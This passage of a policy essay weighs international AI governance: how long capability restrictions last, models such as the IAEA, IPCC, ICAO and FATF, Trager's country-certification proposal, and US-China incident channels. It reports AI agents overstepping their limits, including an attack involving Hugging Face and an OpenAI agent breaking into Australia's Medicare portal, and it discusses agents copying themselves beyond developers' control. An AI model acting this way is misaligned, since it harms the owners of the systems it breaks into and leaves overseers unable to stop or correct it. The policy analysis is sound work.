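The companies were able to stop and investigate, which is evidence against the idea that any loss of control is final. A developer can end a run as long as the model is on computers the developer controls. These cases are much weaker evidence about an agent that has copied itself elsewhere, or one that knows how its developer would try to stop it.

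The slow detection is more worrying. Containment began about a week after the Hugging Face attack had ended, so it could prevent only further harm. If an attack doubled the number of affected computers every day, a week's delay would make it 128 times as large. Some incidents may also have gone unnoticed, in which case the known ones make detection look better than it is.

None of this required AGI. The incidents support measures that make any capable agent's mistakes easier to reverse, such as complete records of its actions, limits on which networks it can reach, and a requirement that its developer quickly report incidents to an outside body. Many of these measures would also count as resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to restrictions.

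### How long a restriction lasts

A company or government that holds back a dangerous model keeps the capability out of general use only until someone publishes an open-weight model that is about as good. Narayanan and Kapoor put that gap at a few months at most, without measuring it. Epoch AI's *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) found that the best open models had taken between 5 and 22 months to match the best closed ones, depending on the test. In October 2025, Epoch AI used its capabilities index to estimate an average lag of about three months.

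The lag may have changed since then. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Xiaomi reported a score of 46 for its open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it said was ahead of other open models. A gap in points doesn't translate directly into months. An average over many tests can also hide a longer lag in one dangerous skill, especially if developers remove the relevant material from their training data.

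The three-month restriction in the earlier example is justified only if people can learn or repair enough in that time. A software company with early access to a model can find and fix many flaws in three months, but hospitals and power companies often take longer than that to install the fixes. The first Western regulators to authorise a Covid-19 vaccine did so about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was unusually fast.

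A government could try to extend the time by also restricting open-weight models, but Chinese companies, including Xiaomi, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, publish many of the strongest ones. An American law could stop American companies from publishing similar models, but it couldn't stop people elsewhere from downloading the Chinese ones. A restriction that lasted much longer than the present lag would therefore need China's cooperation.

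## Whether new institutions would do better

A government that wants to hold back a dangerous capability for more than a few months needs other governments to hold it back too. They could cooperate through existing bodies or new ones. People who argue for governing AGI separately assume that existing bodies can't cope and new ones could. Even if governments need a new body, they still have to decide whether it should cover only AGI or advanced AI in general.

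### Models from other fields

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General soon supported the idea. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), interest in a single institution faded within a year because the problems and the organisations involved were too varied for one body. Most proposals now focus on a particular job, such as inspection or setting standards, and draw on a field where an institution already does that job.

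The IAEA can inspect nuclear programmes because enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce, come from large plants that are hard to hide, and leave measurable traces. Countries that accepted inspectors also got help with nuclear power. Even with these advantages, the agency has a mixed record. It missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s, when inspectors mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared, but in 1992 it found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted.

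Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* argues that nuclear-style verification would be nearly impossible for AI, because people can easily copy, modify and share software. This is right about finished models, but training the strongest ones still takes huge numbers of specialised chips. According to Dickinson's *AI explained*, a summary of the UN scientific panel's preliminary report, the United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent. These two governments could therefore open most of the important sites to inspectors. However, the same chips can train a new model or run an old one, and inspectors can't measure a model's dangers as they measure the enrichment of uranium. Inspectors would be much better at enforcing a limit on computing power, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, than a rule about AGI.

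The usual model for scientific assessment is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which two UN bodies founded in 1988. Scientists write its reports, and governments approve the summaries line by line, so diplomats find it hard to dispute the findings later. Its first report helped to bring about the climate convention of 1992. The panel can't make anyone cut emissions, and they have risen a great deal since.

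The climate panel relies on a large public literature about a system that changes over decades, whereas AI changes within months and companies own much of the best evidence about it. A full climate assessment takes five to seven years. The UN's AI panel reports every year, but even that is slow for AI. If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold between annual reports.

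Aviation is the best-known model for standards. At a 1944 conference in Chicago, the United States wanted airlines free to fly where they liked, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. As Regroup Playbook recounts, governments never really settled that dispute, but their technical subcommittees agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has maintained the standards since, and national regulators enforce them. Countries also put pressure on each other. Since 1992 the United States has stopped airlines from adding American routes if their home regulator fails an assessment.

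AI companies want foreign customers too, so governments could use access to their markets in the same way. They could also copy aviation's reporting rules, which let pilots admit near misses without fear that a court will use the admission against them. But unlike an airline, an AI developer can reach people in a country without entering it, because they can download its model. The Chicago agreement also leaves out military aircraft, and a similar agreement on AI would probably leave out military systems.

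CERN, the European physics laboratory, is the model for joint research. Twelve countries founded it in 1954 because none of them could easily afford the machines its physicists wanted. They were happy to publish the results, since a new particle has little commercial or military value. AI research is also expensive, but its results are worth a lot of money and companies are already paying for it. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* puts private American investment in AI at $286 billion in 2025, while CERN's annual budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs. A joint laboratory for building AGI would start far behind the companies unless governments restricted or absorbed them.

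Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) consider an international monopoly on advanced AI. They argue that it would need less intrusive monitoring than other arrangements, though it might reduce national sovereignty. They compare it with nonproliferation and with a system based on verification, and conclude that it is too soon to say which is most feasible. A joint laboratory that only studied safety would be much easier to create, because companies would gain from its results without giving anything up.

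### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager, one of the three and co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has since made a more definite proposal. In a December *Foreign Affairs* article, Trager (2026) sees little hope that the United States and China will soon agree on a binding treaty about the pace of AI development. He wants governments to create a standards body instead, and thinks they could do it within months.

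His main precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, not a treaty. FATF assesses whether each country's laws and regulators stop money laundering, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fail on public lists. Banks elsewhere then have to examine transactions with the worst offenders more closely, and often decide that doing business there isn't worth the risk. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

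Trager's AI body would work in a similar way:

- Member governments would agree on safety standards. These might ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require outside evaluators to monitor and test companies' systems.
- Countries would have to ensure that AI systems develop their successors only under strict supervision, and that people can stop the process.
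- The body would certify the countries that met the standards and name those that didn't.
- Members could refuse to buy AI products from countries that failed, or to sell them chips, cloud computing and the most capable models.

Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had already proposed certifying countries in this way and controlling exports of specialised hardware to those without a certificate. The new version responds to the attacks by AI agents in 2026, but the basic design doesn't depend on them.

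Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired FATF's risk group, also prefers finance to nuclear weapons as a model. In a May 2026 article for Fortune, she points out that nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. FATF has long made governments responsible for thousands of private firms.

The design shares a weakness with FATF. Laws are public, so it is easy to check whether they require companies to report accidents, but much harder to check whether companies do so. FATF's own 2022 review found that most countries had adopted adequate rules but far fewer applied them effectively. Trager also proposes collecting data from the firms that supply computing power and information from leading developers. That would help, although some of the largest developers own their data centres and would be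 reporting on themselves.

The pressure would also be weakest on the United States and China, where it matters most. Trager suggests that the Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines from countries on the list, and South Korea could withhold memory. A small country would struggle to resist this, but it is hard to imagine the Dutch government cutting off American chipmakers because Congress had failed to pass a law. China already faces restrictions on chips, so the threat of losing access would carry less weight, and the United States might keep the restrictions even if China met every standard. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that American companies need to keep their technological lead. Trager expects both countries to join if their trading partners do, which is most plausible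 if they fear losing customers.

Trager is probably right that governments could set up the body quickly. FATF published its first recommendations within a year of the 1989 summit, but it didn't publish its first list of uncooperative countries until 2000. An AI body might likewise begin writing standards in 2027 but take much longer to punish anyone for ignoring them.

### What governments have set up

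The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel in 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. It can advise but not regulate. According to Dickinson, its preliminary report found more than 40 sets of AI rules and ethical guidelines around the world that were fragmented, inconsistent and rarely tested to see whether they work. It also found that companies carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Governments discussed the findings in Geneva in July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report gives them a common account of the problem but does not require anyone to act on it.

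In September, the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint statement calling for AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, in the Indian Express, reports that the European Union and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, endorsed it. Regroup Playbook later counted more than 30 countries. The United States, China and India did not sign. The signatories want developers to test systems before release and admit independent evaluators, and they want governments to build common safety standards. On a new institution, they ask UN members only to explore whether they need one.

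Such statements may not lead to binding rules, as the UN's work on cyberattacks shows. According to The Indian Express, a group of government experts first met in 2004 and agreed on 11 norms of responsible behaviour in 2015. The General Assembly endorsed the norms, but they remain voluntary, and attacks on critical infrastructure continue.

The United States and China have agreed to something narrower. After their September summit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced regular talks and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI is the administration's abbreviation of "super intelligence"). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints China's statement beside the White House's, and the two are almost identical apart from the name. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke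 into a Chinese power station, such a channel could help Washington quickly and credibly explain that it hadn't ordered an attack.

The US and China still had to decide what counts as an AI incident and who would answer calls about one, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published before their leaders met again in November. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, adds that each country first needs rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a government may not learn of an accident in time to warn the other.

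The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the November summit in Shenzhen produced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Such an agreement would be valuable, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. Bessent had also said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next formal talks. Even if they went ahead as planned, the two countries can share little through this channel until both have domestic reporting rules.

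Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin write in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that no US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it doesn't require them to notify a regulator or set reporting deadlines. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is developing ways to report break-ins and other incidents, but it isn't a regulator. Under the Accord, an outside auditor would report to an independent committee. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) cites Mark Zuckerberg's explanation that this committee is the company's own board of directors.

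In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Australia had no rules for reporting such incidents. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. A law that set a reporting deadline and named an official contact would have addressed these problems without a new international body.

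Public testing is also short of money. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main American testing centre at $15 million and that of Britain's AI Security Institute at nearly $90 million, a smaller gap than the tenfold one that Winter and Bullock describe. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, so the American budget comes to about $250,000 per model, while British developers released only one. Congress could increase the American budget without negotiating with other countries.

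China's government has far more power over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin write that it has no central body for AI safety. Several ministries and agencies share the work, and some lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's strongest models.

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a public body legal power over frontier models. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models, order them to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. It is too early to judge their effect, but they show that an ordinary regulator can have strong powers over advanced AI without a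 special category for AGI.

### If the United States or China stays out

VOA reports that Trump declared the United States opposed to "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. China is friendlier in tone, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi wants the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks. But China hasn't offered to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. If neither country joined, a new body would cover only about a tenth of the leading supercomputers' capacity.

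Other countries still have some influence. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that India, Japan, Brazil, EU members and others should require testing before release and independent audits for access to their combined markets. This could change how American companies treat products they sell abroad, but it would do little about models they use only for their own research, where an intelligence explosion might begin. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* concedes that middle powers can't enforce a pause, but suggests that they could draft standards that neither rival would accept from the other.

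The United States could also act alone. The usual objection is that China would overtake it. According to an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, this is less likely than many people think, because Chinese companies gain a lot from following close behind American ones. They can train their models on the outputs of stronger American models (distillation), wait for datasets to get cheaper, and copy methods that others have paid to discover.

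Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk combines this figure with work by IFP, a think tank, to estimate how far behind they would be without distillation. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. IFP calculates that this should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half.

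These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a slowdown would shrink the American lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling matters equally, each is worth about three and a quarter months. American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about half their present lead, and those that gave up three quarters would lose nearly all of it. A fixed cap would shrink the lead further over time, since Chinese companies would keep adding chips.

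If American companies kept each new model private for another six months, Chinese companies would also wait six months longer to learn from it, so the real gap in their capabilities might stay the same or even widen. But the delay wouldn't slow progress inside the American companies, and slowing that progress is what Amodei most wants.

The analysis makes a fairly good case that a moderate American slowdown doesn't have to wait for a treaty, but the case is weaker for a long one. If Chinese companies used AI to speed up their own research while American companies held back, the disadvantage of slowing down could grow every month. The benefit Chinese companies get from following American ones is also uncertain, and may be shrinking. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data others can harvest from its models by 90 to 99 per cent. If the defences hold, Chinese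 companies will fall further behind anyway, and delaying American releases will take less away from them.

### Cheating, capture and duplication

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that an agreement between rivals can work without perfect verification if they detect cheating often enough and the cheater loses enough when caught. Suppose a country would gain 10 by cheating and lose 40 if caught. A one-in-four chance of detection would reduce its expected gain to zero. She proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on what each must then slow or stop.

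An international agreement on AGI is easiest to enforce when the gain from cheating is modest. If a government believes that the first country to build AGI will dominate all the others, no realistic penalty would deter it from cheating. The premise that AGI differs in kind from other AI therefore makes an agreement seem more necessary but also harder to enforce. Governments that expect large but ordinary advantages from AI have less reason either to sign an agreement or to break it.

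A new body might also come under the control of the companies it is supposed to govern. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the companies would have to create it without the government. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has published a different plan, for an American-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). FINRA is private, but a federal agency supervises it and must approve most of its rules. Without a similar supervisor, an AI standards authority would be much easier for its members to control.

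Even a public regulator can depend too much on a company. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. After the second crash, China and then Europe grounded the aircraft before the United States did. This is a good argument for a system like Trager's, in which many national regulators apply shared standards. If one regulator depends too much on its industry, the others can still refuse the product.

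An international monopoly that owned the world's most powerful AI would be much more tempting to seize than a body that wrote standards, and whoever took control of it might have no rival left to stop them. Tech Policy Press criticises one open letter for calling for new institutions without saying who would control them, and this criticism applies most strongly to a monopoly.

It could still harm poorer countries. Banks sometimes withdraw from a whole country after FATF lists it, and a government with few technical staff might similarly fail an AI assessment and lose access to useful models. The Finnish statement warns that oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. China already offers some poorer countries an alternative. Perfil reports that China has announced a World AI Cooperation Organization with 38 countries, and that the organization aims to help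 developing countries adopt AI.

The complaint about duplication is the easiest to support. The OECD has had AI principles since 2019, and 194 countries adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, though Perfil says they have applied it unevenly. A network of national testing institutes began work in 2024. Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* adds a framework convention on AI and many summits and resolutions, all limited in scope, membership or enforcement. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* argues that governments have become good at writing principles and now need institutions to carry them out. It favours a network of institutes that test systems and share methods over a central authority.

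Another body that published principles would add very little. The most obvious gaps are that companies don't have to report many serious incidents, and that nobody checks whether each country supervises its developers properly. National laws could close most of the first gap, but the second needs an international arrangement because governments are poor judges of their own regulators. This is a reasonable case for something like Trager's body, but it is much narrower than the claim that existing institutions can't cope.

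### Whether AGI should be the remit

Hardly any of these bodies and proposals depend on AGI.

| Body or proposal | What it covers |
|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The opportunities, risks and effects of AI |
| Finland's joint statement | AI in general |
| US–China channel | "AI incidents" in China's text, "SI incidents" in the American one |
| White House Accord | Companies' controls on training and testing AI |
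| EU AI Office | General-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable |
| Trager's standards body | Biological risks, threats to infrastructure, AI that develops its successors |
| Wagman's pact | Agreed warning signs of dangerous capabilities |
| OpenAI founders' proposal of 2023 | Superintelligence |
| UN Council panel's convention | AGI |

Görgen points out that the American executive order on the new name defines super intelligence exactly as the law already defined AI, so using the term does not make the American documents exceptions.

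Bengio's account of the UN panel suggests that diplomats may avoid the term AGI because it is controversial. Its absence therefore doesn't prove that a body for AGI would be useless. Still, most of the work doesn't need the term. Inspectors can count chips, evaluators can test whether a model helps make a pathogen, and a government can report a runaway agent to its rival without deciding whether the agent is generally intelligent.

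The international monopoly is different because it does need a separate category, with a definition good enough to enforce. Governments would never hand all AI development, including spam filters and tools for reading X-rays, to one organisation. They would have to say which systems only the monopoly could build, and AGI or superintelligence is the most natural place to draw that line. Any plan for sharing ownership of AGI, or the wealth it produced, would need a similar category and definition.

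Governments don't have to decide whether AGI needs its own institution before they set up a general AI body. FATF began with money laundering and, as Trager notes, adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Members of the AI body could likewise extend its remit if its rules didn't fit a new system.
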